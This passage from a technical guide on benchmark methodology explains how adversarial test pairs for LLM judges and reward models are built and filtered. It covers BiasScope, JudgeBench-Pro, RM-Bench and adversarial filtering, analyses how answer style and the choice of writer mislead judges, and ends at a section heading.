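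*BiasScope* is also a way to discover which styles mislead a particular judge. It starts with a list of seven known biases, including preferences for long answers and for appeals to authority, and then repeats these steps:

1. Take the worse answer from each pair in RewardBench, and have a "teacher" model rewrite it to appeal to a bias chosen at random from the list. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, as the teacher.
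2. Have the judge under test compare the rewritten answer with the preferred one and explain its choice.
3. Collect the pairs that the judge gets wrong, and have it explain each wrong choice in more depth.
4. Give the explanations to the teacher, which names and defines the bias behind each mistake, if it finds one.
5. Merge similar biases and remove those already on the list.
6. Test each remaining bias on JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs that each contain one objectively correct answer. The teacher rewrites all the worse answers to appeal to that bias, and the judge compares the pairs again.
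7. Add the bias to the list if the judge makes more mistakes than it did on the original pairs.

The last step uses the judge's error rate, which is 100% minus its accuracy. If D is the original JudgeBench and D_b is the version rewritten for bias b, then b joins the list when

Err(D_b) > Err(D)

The process stops when a round adds nothing new, or after four rounds. The deeper explanations in step 3 helped it find slightly more biases, 48 instead of 43 in the smallest judge and 27 instead of 25 in another.

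Lai and colleagues ran the loop on seven fairly small open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Averaged over the biases that passed, the judges' error rates rose by 6.9 percentage points, from about 42.5% to 49.4%, which is close to guessing. The largest rise was 10.8 points, for Llama-3.1-8B, and the smallest was 4.5 points, for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was already near chance. Errors rose most on mathematics, by 11.1 points. Lai and colleagues suggest that biases raise error rates more on easier questions, but the judges' error rates also started lowest on mathematics, so they had more room to rise.

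The 6.9-point figure is probably somewhat too high, because the loop chooses biases and measures their effect on the same pairs. A bias with no real effect is about as likely to raise the measured error rate by chance as to lower it, and the loop keeps only those that raise it. For one judge, Qwen3-8B, it kept a bias called "moral licensing" that raised the error rate by 0.4 points, or two or three pairs, although that judge's error rate on the unchanged pairs varied by 0.5 points between rounds. Chance can't account for most of the effect, though, since appeals to a preference for elaborate answers raised the same judge's error rate by 10.1 points, and appeals to a preference for explanations raised it by 8.4.

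### What the restyling changed

The rewritten answers might have misled judges for reasons other than style, such as the teacher accidentally correcting some of them. Lai and colleagues had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, check whether the two answers in each pair reached the same result. The results matched in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the rewritten ones, so accidental corrections could explain at most about 2 of the 6.9 points.

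Length is harder to rule out. To check it, Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten RewardBench answers back to roughly their original length and tested them on two of the judges.

| Version of the worse answer | Llama's error rate | Mistral's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 34.7% |
| Rewritten for various biases | 46.4% | 54.7% |
| The same, cut to the original length | 27.9% | 36.1% |

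They conclude that length is not the main cause, because the error rates stayed above the original ones even after the cut. But the cut removed about nine-tenths of the rise in error rates. Length probably accounts for less than that, because the cut also removed the ends of the answers, which would make any answer less convincing. A fairer test would have the teacher rewrite each answer to a fixed length.

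It is also unclear how much the particular biases matter. The list for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes preferences for both complex and simple explanations, and for both elaborate and concise answers. If rewriting an answer in either of two opposite styles misleads the judge, the cause may be rewriting by a much larger model, whatever the style. Results with different teachers give this idea some support. Llama-3.1-8B's error rate was 41.7% on the original pairs, 47.7% when a teacher with 20 billion parameters did the rewriting, and 53.8% when one with 120 billion did. A simple control would be to ask the teacher to rewrite the wrong answers without mentioning any bias. Without that control, the results show that restyling misleads judges but are weaker evidence about which styles do it.

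### JudgeBench-Pro

Lai and colleagues then used the rewriting step to build a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro. They took ten biases that the loop had found in Qwen2.5-1.5B and made ten versions of each of JudgeBench's 620 pairs. Of these 6,200 pairs, they kept the 1,341 that another model, Qwen3-32B, judged wrongly whichever answer came first. Four researchers then checked the answers by hand, with at least two people on each pair, and removed 163 pairs in which both answers came to the same result, leaving 1,178. These come from at most 620 questions, so many share a question, and the set holds less independent evidence than its size suggests.

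Length matters much less here. The rewritten answers average 488 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 450 before rewriting and 438 for the preferred answers.

Lai and colleagues tested five models that were strong at the time, though newer ones have since overtaken them.

| Judge | Error rate on JudgeBench | Error rate on JudgeBench-Pro | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% | 38.0 |
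| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% | 30.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% | 24.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% | 8.5 |

The average rise is 25.9 points. (In one passage, Lai and colleagues mistakenly give this figure as the average error rate, which is actually 53.2%.) Three of the five judges did worse than chance, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly better. GPT-4o chose the right answer only about a quarter of the time.

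Restyling did not cause all of this rise. The filter kept pairs that Qwen3-32B judged wrongly, presumably in some cases because the questions were hard. Other judges would struggle with those questions even in their original form. The table compares the surviving pairs with all of JudgeBench, so it combines the effects of restyling and of choosing harder questions. Running the judges on the original versions of the surviving pairs would separate the two effects.

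Doubao's result suggests that most of the labels are correct, since a judge could hardly agree with 80% of them otherwise. It also suggests that a judge can ignore style when it can work out the answer itself. Doubao's error rate on logical reasoning fell from 5.3% to 2.0%, even though these pairs were supposed to be harder. But its error rate on mathematics rose from 6.8% to 21.9%, so being good at a subject did not always keep style from misleading it.

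### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Models made the errors in JudgeBench-Pro while trying to answer correctly, whereas GPTOut and the erroneous response method use planted errors. A judge's score on planted errors matters only if it helps predict how the judge will handle the errors it meets in use. Park and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their hand-written test cases, which contain deceptive patterns that real models may rarely produce.

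While building the factuality part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues compared wrong answers that models had given naturally with wrong answers from models told to make subtle factual errors. Reward models did worse on the natural errors. In one published example, a wrong answer explains the difference between Test and one-day cricket partly by a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes, which is not a rule in either. The error looks planted, and a judge wouldn't need to know much about cricket to doubt it.

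The difference probably has two causes. A model that makes a mistake on purpose has to invent something, while a natural mistake often reflects a common misconception, which the judge may share. The questions probably differ too, because natural errors are more common on questions that models find hard, but a model can plant an error in the answer to an easy one. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that planted errors are easier to detect in answers to the same question.

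Malik and colleagues also found that judges' scores on the different versions of the factuality test were highly correlated (above 0.85). Planted errors may therefore be good enough for ranking judges, even if they inflate every judge's score. The final test mixes planted and natural errors because natural errors alone would have left too few questions.

Some planted errors are very hard to detect. A wrong concept applied consistently, for example, is harder to notice than an invented cricket rule. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, four AI judges examined solution steps with and without planted defects. A defect counted as caught only if the judge flagged the defective version and not the other, so a judge couldn't score well by flagging everything. No judge labelled more than about a third of the conceptual defects as errors. Even when the vaguer label "Other" was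 counted, the best result was 33 out of 60. These results don't contradict those of Malik and colleagues, which concern facts in whole answers rather than single steps in technical work.

A builder can measure how closely planted errors match real ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes such a check for multiplication problems. The researchers collected 100 worked solutions in which a model had made calculation errors, then checked whether their program had planted the same errors. Among about 100,000 planted errors, they found nearly all of the model's errors. Matching errors is unusually easy in multiplication, because it only requires comparing the wrong numbers. For an essay or a medical explanation, a builder would have to sort both sets of errors into kinds and compare the proportions.

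Training on those planted errors failed to teach models to correct their own mistakes, even though the errors closely matched natural ones. This result is about training rather than judging, but it is a reason not to assume that findings about planted errors also hold for natural errors with the same content. The safest approach is to include some natural errors in a test and report the judge's accuracy on them separately.

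### When the judge also wrote the distractors

Because GPT-4 wrote the distractors in GPTOut, Zeng and colleagues warned that judges based on GPT-4 might have an unfair advantage on that subset, but they did not test this. The idea is plausible because a model that plants an error on purpose can usually produce the right answer too, so it should recognise the error as a judge. Natural errors should have the opposite effect, because a model that made a mistake when it couldn't produce the right answer may well accept the same mistake when judging.

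A judge may also favour answers in its own style. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models built on a given language model ranked answers from that model or its close relatives slightly higher than other reward models did. In a test pair, this bias would make the judge more likely to choose a distractor it had written, which would lower its score.

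LLMBar's published scores show no sign that GPT-4 had a large advantage in judging its own distractors, which are in the GPTOut subset. With a plain prompt, GPT-4's accuracy was 33 points higher than ChatGPT's on GPTOut, compared with 46 points on Neighbor, 47 on GPTInst and 38 on Manual. A large advantage would be expected to make GPT-4's lead largest on GPTOut, but it was smallest there. This evidence is only indirect. Several weak judges also scored higher on GPTOut than on the other adversarial subsets, perhaps because its distractors were less attractive, and an easier subset would by itself shrink GPT-4's lead.

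*EngTrace* tests favouritism more directly, although on ordinary solutions rather than distractors. A panel of three judges assessed each model's work, and removing the judge from the same family as that model changed its score by at most 0.006, no more than removing one of the others. Although the judges showed little sign of favouritism, they were very inaccurate. Excluding one model's solutions, each judge accepted 90 to 97% of the incorrect steps it saw.

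The model that checks the distractors may matter as much as the one that writes them. Park and colleagues kept only errors that GPT-4 could recognise, which should help GPT-4 if it later judges the same pairs. Such filtering does not guarantee that the model will judge correctly, though. Malik and colleagues kept a factuality question only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet had picked the labelled answer as the most accurate of the four, yet when they later used the same model as a judge, it chose the labelled answer only 73.3% of the time. They had prompted the judge for the best answer or for a rating, not for the most accurate answer, and that change was apparently enough to alter many verdicts.

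To measure the writer's advantage properly, a builder can have two models, A and B, each write distractors for the same instructions, and then have both judge both sets. If acc(A, B) is A's accuracy on the distractors that B wrote, the advantage is

[acc(A, A) − acc(A, B)] − [acc(B, A) − acc(B, B)]

Suppose A scores 80% on its own distractors and 70% on B's, while B scores 75% on A's distractors and 65% on its own. A does 10 points better on its own set and B does 10 points worse on its own, so the result is 10 − 10 = 0. A's distractors are easier for both models. A positive result would mean that the models do better on their own distractors than the difficulty of the two sets can explain, and a negative result would mean that they do worse. A builder who can't run this comparison should use a writer from a different model family than any of the judges.

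### Choosing a method

Restyling usually works best when the builder has questions with known answers and a supply of wrong answers from real models. The errors occurred naturally, and the original pair serves as a control. If a judge gets the original pair right and the restyled pair wrong, the rewriting probably changed its verdict. The builder should include a neutral rewrite, keep the length about the same and check that the wrong answer is still wrong. The method works less well for open-ended requests, which have no final answer to keep fixed.

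Naming the error is better for finding out which kinds of fault a judge misses. For example, a company that uses a judge to check summaries and worries most about omissions could plant one omission in each of several hundred summaries. It should also test the judge on some real omissions. If the judge does much worse on those, the planted ones are too easy.

Asking for a convincing wrong answer without specifying the kind of error is the quickest method to try and the least predictable. It can produce errors the builder would not have thought of, but the builder has to read every result and should expect to discard most of them. It is most useful at the start of a project, when a few dozen attempts may suggest specific kinds of error to ask for later.

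## Choosing a weaker and a stronger writer

The choice of writers for the preferred answer and the distractor largely determines which answer looks better. Builders of ordinary test pairs often save money by having a stronger model write the better answer and a weaker model write the worse one, as Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *RM-Bench*, a benchmark for reward models. The stronger model is usually right, so the labels need little checking, but a judge can score well just by recognising a strong model's style.

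LLMBar reversed the roles in its Neighbor subset, taking the better answers from LLaMA-7B and the distractors from text-davinci-003, ChatGPT or people. Park and colleagues did the same for their off-topic pairs, taking the better answers from GPT-3.5 or an existing dataset and the worse ones from GPT-4. As a result, the worse answer tends to be more polished.

The two writers were sometimes close in ability. For some GPTInst pairs, Zeng and colleagues used a dataset's own answer as the preferred one. For instructions from Alpaca, that answer came from text-davinci-003, which was not much weaker than the ChatGPT model that wrote the distractor.

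Reversing the roles also limits how hard the instructions can be, because the weaker writer has to get the answer right. LLaMA-7B could not reliably find the surface area of a cube, so on difficult mathematics it would almost never produce a usable preferred answer. The method suits easy instructions, where the distractor is wrong because it answers a different instruction.

### A simple model of the judge's choice

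A small formula shows why the choice of writers matters so much. It is only an illustration. Suppose a judge picks the preferred answer with probability

σ(a·ΔC − b·ΔS), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

ΔC is how much more correct the preferred answer is than the distractor, and ΔS is how much better the distractor's surface quality is. The weights a and b describe how strongly the judge responds to each. This is the usual reward model formula, rewritten. If a reward model scores each answer as a·C + b·S, the predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, a·ΔC − b·ΔS.

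In the table below, a·ΔC is always 2, so the judge is equally good at recognising correctness in every row.

| Which answer looks better | b·ΔS | Chance of picking the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| The preferred answer, clearly | −2.4 | 99% |
| Neither | 0 | 88% |
| The distractor, slightly | 0.75 | 78% |
| The distractor, clearly | 2.4 | 40% |

Using a stronger writer for the distractor raises ΔS without changing ΔC, so the judge becomes less accurate even though the distractor is no less wrong. Raising b·ΔS from 0.75 to 2.4 cuts the judge's accuracy from 78% to 40%.

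Under the formula, two different judges can also get the same score. A judge with a·ΔC = 2 and b·ΔS = 2.4 scores 40%, and so does one with a·ΔC = 0.6 and b·ΔS = 1. The second judge is much worse at recognising correctness but less swayed by polish. On pairs where both answers look equally good, the first would score 88% and the second 65%. A builder needs pairs with different values of ΔS to tell the two judges apart.

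### When the writer gives away the label

The main flaw in reversing the roles is that b can be negative, because some judges may favour short or plain answers. If the weaker writer is right in every pair, such a judge scores well even if it can't tell which answer is correct. In LLMBar's pair about Catalonia, the preferred answer is one sentence and the distractor is a paragraph. In the cube pair, the preferred answer is just a number and the distractor is an explanation. A judge that always picked the shorter answer would get both pairs right.

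The remedy is to include both right and wrong answers from each writer. The next table compares two imaginary judges. One picks the right answer 90% of the time, whoever wrote it. The other picks the plainer answer 90% of the time, whether or not it is right. When both answers come from the same writer, they look equally plain, so the second judge can only guess.

| Writer of the right answer | Writer of the wrong answer | Discerning judge | Judge that prefers plainness |
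|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Stronger | 90% | 90% |
| Weaker | Weaker | 90% | 50% |
| Stronger | Stronger | 90% | 50% |
| Stronger | Weaker | 90% | 10% |
| Average | | 90% | 50% |

A builder who uses the reversed roles fills only the top row, where the two judges tie. The bottom row contains the ordinary pairs that misleading sets were meant to replace, but it separates these judges best. A judge that prefers polish would show the opposite pattern, with 10% in the top row and 90% in the bottom one. A preference in either direction doesn't raise the average over all four rows.

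Neighbour instructions make the crossed design fairly easy to build. If both writers answer the original instruction and its neighbour, the four answers fill all four rows. In the cube example, the strong model would also calculate the area, and the weak one would also explain the formula. The builder would have to check two right answers for each instruction instead of one.

A mismatch between writers has already undermined part of RewardBench, a widely used test. In its mathematics pairs, people wrote the right solutions and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) criticises these pairs because the right and wrong solutions take such different forms. The human solutions are typically shorter and less detailed, according to *AceMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics. The shorter solution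 was therefore usually the right one, and accuracy on these pairs rose above 95%.

Kim and colleagues also object to drawing conclusions from a single wrong solution per problem. For each problem, their benchmark, RewardMATH, has one right solution, rewritten by GPT-4, and nine wrong ones. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) reports that the solutions come from a pool of 14 models. A reward model has to rank the right solution first, and most did so on about 30% of the problems or fewer.

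Part of that drop comes from having nine wrong solutions instead of one. A reward model that ranks the right solution above any single wrong one 95% of the time would rank it above all nine 0.95⁹ = 63% of the time if its mistakes were independent, and more often if they overlapped. The extra wrong solutions can therefore explain at most about half of the fall from 95% to 30%. The closer match in style may explain much of the rest, but the wrong solutions may also be harder to reject.

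Training data may also explain the high scores on RewardBench's reasoning pairs. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) suspect this in *JudgeBench* because many reward models train on PRM800K, a collection of solutions to mathematics problems. The two explanations are compatible, since a reward model trained on similar solutions could have learned that the terse ones are right.

### Taking both answers from one model

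Tan and colleagues avoid the mismatch by having one model write both answers. They say that if two models write them, the weaker model's mistakes may be too easy to spot, and judges may go by each model's distinctive style or favour their own answers.

They begin with difficult questions that have known answers, such as college exam questions, logic puzzles and programming problems. Then they follow these steps:

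1. Sample several answers to each question from one strong model.
2. Check every answer automatically, by comparing its result with the known one or running its code.
3. Have a second model, GPT-4o mini, check the answers too, and drop any on which the two checks disagree.
4. Drop the questions that the strong model always got right or always got wrong.
5. Pair a right answer with a wrong one for each remaining question.

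The second check matters because the automatic check sometimes rejected a correct answer over a small formatting difference. A pair containing that answer would have two correct answers, and a judge could match the label just by looking at the format.

The design rests on the idea that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The results support this. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores were 64.6% and 64.3%. The scores matched less closely within individual subjects. All four models in this comparison were better at solving the programming problems than at judging solutions to them, but in mathematics they were all better at judging.

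Pairs in which one model wrote both answers should be especially hard for that model to judge. To measure this, Tan and colleagues built 350 pairs with GPT-4o and 270 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lai and colleagues later restyled all 620 pairs.

| Judge | GPT-4o's pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pairs | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.1% | 32.2% | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% | 36.7% | −4.2 |
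| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.3% | 45.2% | −7.1 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% | −2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% | −19.5 |

(A judge had to pick the right answer in both orders, or pick it once and call a tie once. Scores below 50% therefore don't show that the wrong answers attracted it.)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from first place to third when it judged its own pairs. The formula for a writer's advantage gives (56.6 − 53.9) − (64.3 − 44.8) = −16.8 points, a large disadvantage. The second set has a higher share of general knowledge questions, but that explains almost none of Claude's drop, because its accuracy on GPT-4o's pairs was similar in every subject. Builders using this method should leave the writer out of the judge ranking, or build sets with several writers and report each set separately.

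Malik and colleagues used one writer for a different reason in Precise Instruction Following, a part of RewardBench 2. Each of its 160 prompts adds a constraint that a program can check, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. Only one of the four answers meets the constraint. All four come from the same model, which keeps their general quality similar. If the writers differed in ability, the answer that met the constraint might be poor in other ways, and one that missed it might be excellent, so it would be unclear which was better.

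The same doubt applies to LLMBar. Zeng and colleagues settle it by making instruction following the only criterion. That works for a judge whose prompt includes the criterion, but a reward model outputs a single score for overall quality, which may reasonably include some credit for much better writing.

One-model pairs also have a drawback, because the two answers tend to look about equally good, so ΔS is near zero. These pairs are a good test of whether a judge recognises correctness, but a weak test of whether polish would mislead it.

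### Judges that favour one writer

Using two writers also lets a judge's bias towards one of them affect the result. For example, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built from. The researchers compared ranks rather than raw scores because two reward models can use completely different scales. The bias was statistically significant and remained when they compared only reward models trained on the same preference data, so the data alone did not cause it. The data did have an effect, since reward models trained on preferences collected for the Tulu family of models favoured Tulu's answers more than other reward models did.

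This can distort a comparison between judges. Suppose Llama writes every preferred answer and Qwen every distractor. A reward model built on Llama then has a small advantage on every pair, and one built on Qwen has a small disadvantage. Adding more pairs won't remove this effect, because it is always in the same direction. Swapping the writers in half of the pairs would balance it.

Favouritism may matter less when the judge has a source to check against. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) changed one fact in the passages that GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each had to answer from. For example, a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games became a 35% rise. All three models then judged every answer against the original passages, without knowing what had changed.

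Comparing the judges' verdicts on the same answers controls for differences in writing quality. On the 275 questions that passed every check, a judge caught the false claim in its own model's answers on average 0.5 points less often than the other two judges did. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to +1.7, so there may be no effect. Gemini caught the claim in its own answers 6 points more often than the other judges did, while GPT and Grok each caught it in their own answers almost 4 points less often. Selvam and Ghosh treat these per-judge figures as exploratory.

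All three judges did worst on Grok's answers. Selvam and Ghosh attribute much of the variation between writers to how each writer handled the altered evidence. Grok declined to answer or called the evidence insufficient in 25% of cases, compared with 5% for GPT. A writer's habits can make its answers harder to judge even when it is no stronger or more polished than the others.

Their method could also produce well-matched test pairs. If one model answered once from the true passages and once from the altered ones, the same writer would have produced both answers with the same effort, but only one would be right.

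### Crossing style with correctness

A builder who uses two writers gets whatever difference in style they have. Liu and colleagues instead controlled the style directly in RM-Bench. GPT-4o wrote both answers for most of the benchmark. For chat questions, they prompted it to insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked the results. For mathematics and programming, they sampled several answers and used a program to find a right one and a wrong one. The exception is requests that a model should refuse, where GPT-4o wrote the refusals and an uncensored version of Llama wrote the harmful answers.

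GPT-4o then wrote two plainer versions of every answer, one without formatting and one with only the key information. Each prompt therefore has three right answers and three wrong ones, which makes nine comparisons.

| | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right answer: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
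| **Right answer: detailed and formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the Hard group, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, as in LLMBar, while in the Easy group the right answer does, as in ordinary test pairs. The difference between a judge's Easy and Hard scores comes from style, because the same answers appear in all three groups.

The right and wrong answers can differ by a single word. In an example about Schrödinger's cat, the right answer describes the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model scored the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding an empty closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score by 0.19, to 4.66.

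Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models and list the 20 with the best averages. Thirteen of these scored below 50% on the Hard comparisons. The Easy and Hard scores are also enough to estimate both parts of the simple formula, if the gap in style is equally large in both groups. Let L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which reverses σ. Then

a·ΔC = [L(Easy) + L(Hard)] / 2

b·ΔS = [L(Easy) − L(Hard)] / 2

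The formula predicts a Normal score of σ(a·ΔC), which the published results make it possible to check.

| Reward model | Easy | Hard | a·ΔC | b·ΔS | Predicted Normal | Actual Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 46.6% | 0.98 | 1.11 | 72.7% | 74.7% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 56.1% | 0.85 | 0.60 | 70.0% | 71.4% |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b | 90.7% | 34.5% | 0.82 | 1.46 | 69.4% | 69.7% |
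| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 69.4% | 0.56 | −0.26 | 63.7% | 67.6% |

The predictions are within four points of the actual scores, which is good for a crude formula. By this estimate, Nemotron and the BTRM model are about equally good at recognising correct answers, and the gap of more than 20 points between their Hard scores comes almost entirely from differences in how much style affects their judgments.

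SOLAR is a judge that prefers plain answers. It did better when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. Its Hard score was the best of the 20 judges, more than 13 points ahead of Nemotron's, so it would have come first on a set made only of misleading pairs. But when both answers had the same style, 13 of the other 19 judges did better.

The grid also has weaknesses. In chat, the wrong detailed answers average 406 tokens and the right ones 351, so even the Normal comparisons slightly favour a judge biased towards short answers. The gap in style also varies by subject. Formatted answers are about ten times as long as concise ones in chat, but only a third longer in programming. Finally, shortening a wrong answer to about 40 tokens can easily remove the error and make the answer right, so a builder who copies this design should check the concise versions again after the rewriting.

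### Baselines that see only the surface

Whichever writers a builder chooses, they can measure how well a judge could score without reading for meaning. The simplest baseline always picks the shorter answer. It will often do well on a set made only of misleading pairs, because the distractors are usually longer. If the baseline scores 75%, a judge's score of 75% is no evidence that the judge does more than compare lengths. The builder should publish the baseline's score or add pairs in which the right answer is longer.

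To find the point at which length begins to matter, Park and colleagues grouped LLMBar's pairs by how much longer the distractor was than the preferred answer. They then tested a judge that they had trained on ordinary human preferences. Its accuracy dropped once the distractor was more than twice as long. In their own 80 hand-made test cases, they therefore kept the longer answer to less than twice the length of the shorter one, except in the cases about length itself. The threshold comes from a single judge, so it is only a rough guide.

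A small classifier can test for subtler signs. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) used two in *Personalized RewardBench*, which tests whether judges can pick the answer that suits a particular user. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers, one to meet a list of the user's needs and the other to avoid meeting them. The classifiers were then used to tell the preferred answers from the rejected ones by style. One used only the frequency of 150 common function words, such as "the" and "of". The other used five measurements, including length, average sentence length and the amount of punctuation.

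Across three subject areas, the classifiers were right 61 to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues correctly conclude that style alone cannot reliably separate the answers, but it still carries a usable signal. On arts and entertainment, the function-word classifier scored 65.0%, higher than 9 of the 17 off-the-shelf judges they tested. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, because the classifier had trained on labelled answers from the same benchmark. It also does not show that the judges used the signal.

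The signal may be stronger than 65% suggests, because the classifiers seem to have labelled one answer at a time, whereas a judge can compare two. If the style scores follow a normal distribution, 65% on single answers corresponds to about 71% on pairs. A builder should therefore run the baseline on the same pairs as the judge. It also helps to report the judge's accuracy separately on the pairs where the style baseline picks the distractor.

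Ma and colleagues also had another model, Qwen2.5-32B, paraphrase every answer with different words and sentence structures but the same meaning, and then reran six reward models. The models' average accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +0.8 points, so they had not relied much on Gemini's exact wording. But a paraphrase usually keeps the length, the order of points and the level of detail, and a judge could still rely on those. Retraining the style classifiers on the paraphrased answers would show how much of the signal had survived.

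Stable accuracy after paraphrasing is useful evidence that the judge did not rely on a shortcut in the wording, but a drop is only weak evidence that it did. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues found that even minor changes to the input could make reward models much less accurate, sometimes worse than chance. A drop may therefore mean that the judge relied on a stylistic clue, or only that it is sensitive to small changes of any kind.

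### What a gap in strength still offers

In 2023, LLaMA-7B's answers were often plainer than ChatGPT's. Even small models now write fluently, so answers from a weaker and a stronger writer may no longer differ much in surface quality.

For the factuality part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues compared sets in which one model wrote all four answers with sets that mixed answers from a pool of nine models, from small open ones to GPT-4o. Mixing should make a set easier, because the stronger models will write more of the right answers and a judge can then pick them out by style. They found no clear difference in difficulty, so differences in style between these writers seem to have had little effect, at least on questions of fact. This is not a direct test of LLMBar's method, though, because they mixed the writers at random instead of always having the stronger one write the distractor.

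Differences in style still mislead judges when a builder creates them on purpose. In *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), five fairly small reward models averaged 52.5% on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, hardly better than guessing. This figure isn't comparable with the original RM-Bench results. The InternLM2 7B reward model scores 58.3% in *BiasReducer* and 45.1% in the original paper, probably because the two teams averaged the comparisons differently. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, so the difficulty came from the style instructions and did not require a weaker writer.

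A stronger writer may now be more useful because its mistakes are harder to spot. All five of Tan and colleagues' judges did worse on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pairs than on GPT-4o's, even GPT-4o, which should have found its own pairs harder. Tan and colleagues conclude that Claude was the better reasoner and that its right and wrong answers were harder to tell apart. They tested only two writers, and the two sets contained different questions, but the explanation is plausible because a model that reasons well usually goes wrong late or in a small way, leaving most of its wrong answer sound.

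A good default for a new set is to have one strong model write both the right and the wrong answer, then make a plain and a polished version of each. The builder can pair the polished wrong answer with the plain right one in half of the pairs, do the reverse in the other half, and report the two halves separately. Using two or more strong models as writers would guard against a set that is unusually hard for one judge.

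Using a weaker and a stronger model as the writers is still worthwhile when the judge will have to compare such models in practice. For example, a company might use a judge to decide whether a small, cheap model can replace a large one for answering customers. The serious mistake would be to reject a correct answer from the small model because the large model's wrong answer reads better. Pairs written by those two models test for this mistake, and they include writing habits that a prompt asking for plain style might not reproduce. The test also needs pairs in which the large model is right, because otherwise a judge that always favours the small model would get a perfect score.

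## Keeping only the pairs that fool a model

Even with well-chosen writers, many candidate pairs turn out to be easy. A borrowed answer may be plainly off topic, or a planted error may be obvious. Builders therefore often run one or more models on the candidates and keep only the pairs those models judge wrongly. This method is called adversarial filtering, and the models used are called filter models. Filtering saves a lot of reading, but it also changes what the scores mean, especially for the filter models.

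### From common-sense tests to judge tests

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced adversarial filtering for a test of everyday common sense. Each question gives the beginning of a video caption and four endings, and a model has to pick the real one. When people write the wrong answers for such tests, they leave clues in their style, and simple models can score well by following the clues. Zellers and colleagues instead had a language model write 1,023 wrong endings for each caption, then searched for the ones that style did not give away:

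1. Split the questions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train a classifier on the larger part to tell real endings from generated ones, using features such as length and word choice.
3. In the smaller part, replace wrong endings that the classifier spots easily with ones it finds more convincing.
4. Repeat with a new split until the classifier does little better than chance.

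After crowd workers had checked the results, people answered 88% of the questions correctly and the best models less than 60%. But BERT, a language model that Google released the same year, soon passed 86%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that BERT had learned clues too subtle for the original classifiers. Even without the beginning of the caption, BERT scored 74.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. They built a new test with longer passages and used the largest version of BERT as the filter model. People scored 95.6% on it and BERT 47.3%.

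Retraining a large model in every round is expensive. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, therefore developed a lighter method, AFLite, for a set of fill-in-the-blank questions. They converted each question into an embedding once, using a model called RoBERTa, and trained 64 simple classifiers on random subsets of the embeddings. Each question then received a score:

score = correct predictions / all predictions

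AFLite scored each question using only classifiers that had not trained on it. It removed the highest-scoring questions, up to 500 at a time, if they scored at least 0.75, and stopped when fewer than 500 qualified. It kept 12,282 of about 44,000 questions.

Builders of judge tests use a simpler version, in which they run existing judges on the candidate pairs and count the verdicts. SWAG's classifiers used only style, so any question they got wrong was one where style didn't help. But a judge reads the instruction and both answers, and it can fail because of polish, missing knowledge, a misread instruction or a wrong label. Filtering with a judge therefore keeps pairs that fool it for any of these reasons.

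### Two rules for judge tests

Zeng and colleagues filtered LLMBar's adversarial candidates with four ChatGPT judges, each using a different prompt from AlpacaFarm. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, giving eight votes per pair. They dropped a pair if most of its votes were right, and read the remaining pairs themselves.

LLMBar's filter keeps a pair that gets four right votes and four wrong ones. A judge that always picks the first answer casts one of each on every pair, because it sees the pair in both orders. With four such judges, every candidate would pass the filter, however easy. Some pairs may have survived because ChatGPT was sensitive to order rather than because the distractor was attractive.

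Park and colleagues filtered OffsetBias, their collection of training pairs, with GPT-3.5 and a small judge that they had trained on human preferences. The filter kept a pair if either model misjudged it. Together with their quality checks, this step removed about 60% of the generated pairs and left 8,504, which implies that they started with roughly 21,000. A lenient rule makes sense for training data, where volume matters and some easy examples do little harm, but in a test, easy pairs take up space and make judges look more alike.

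### How many of the surviving pairs are hard?

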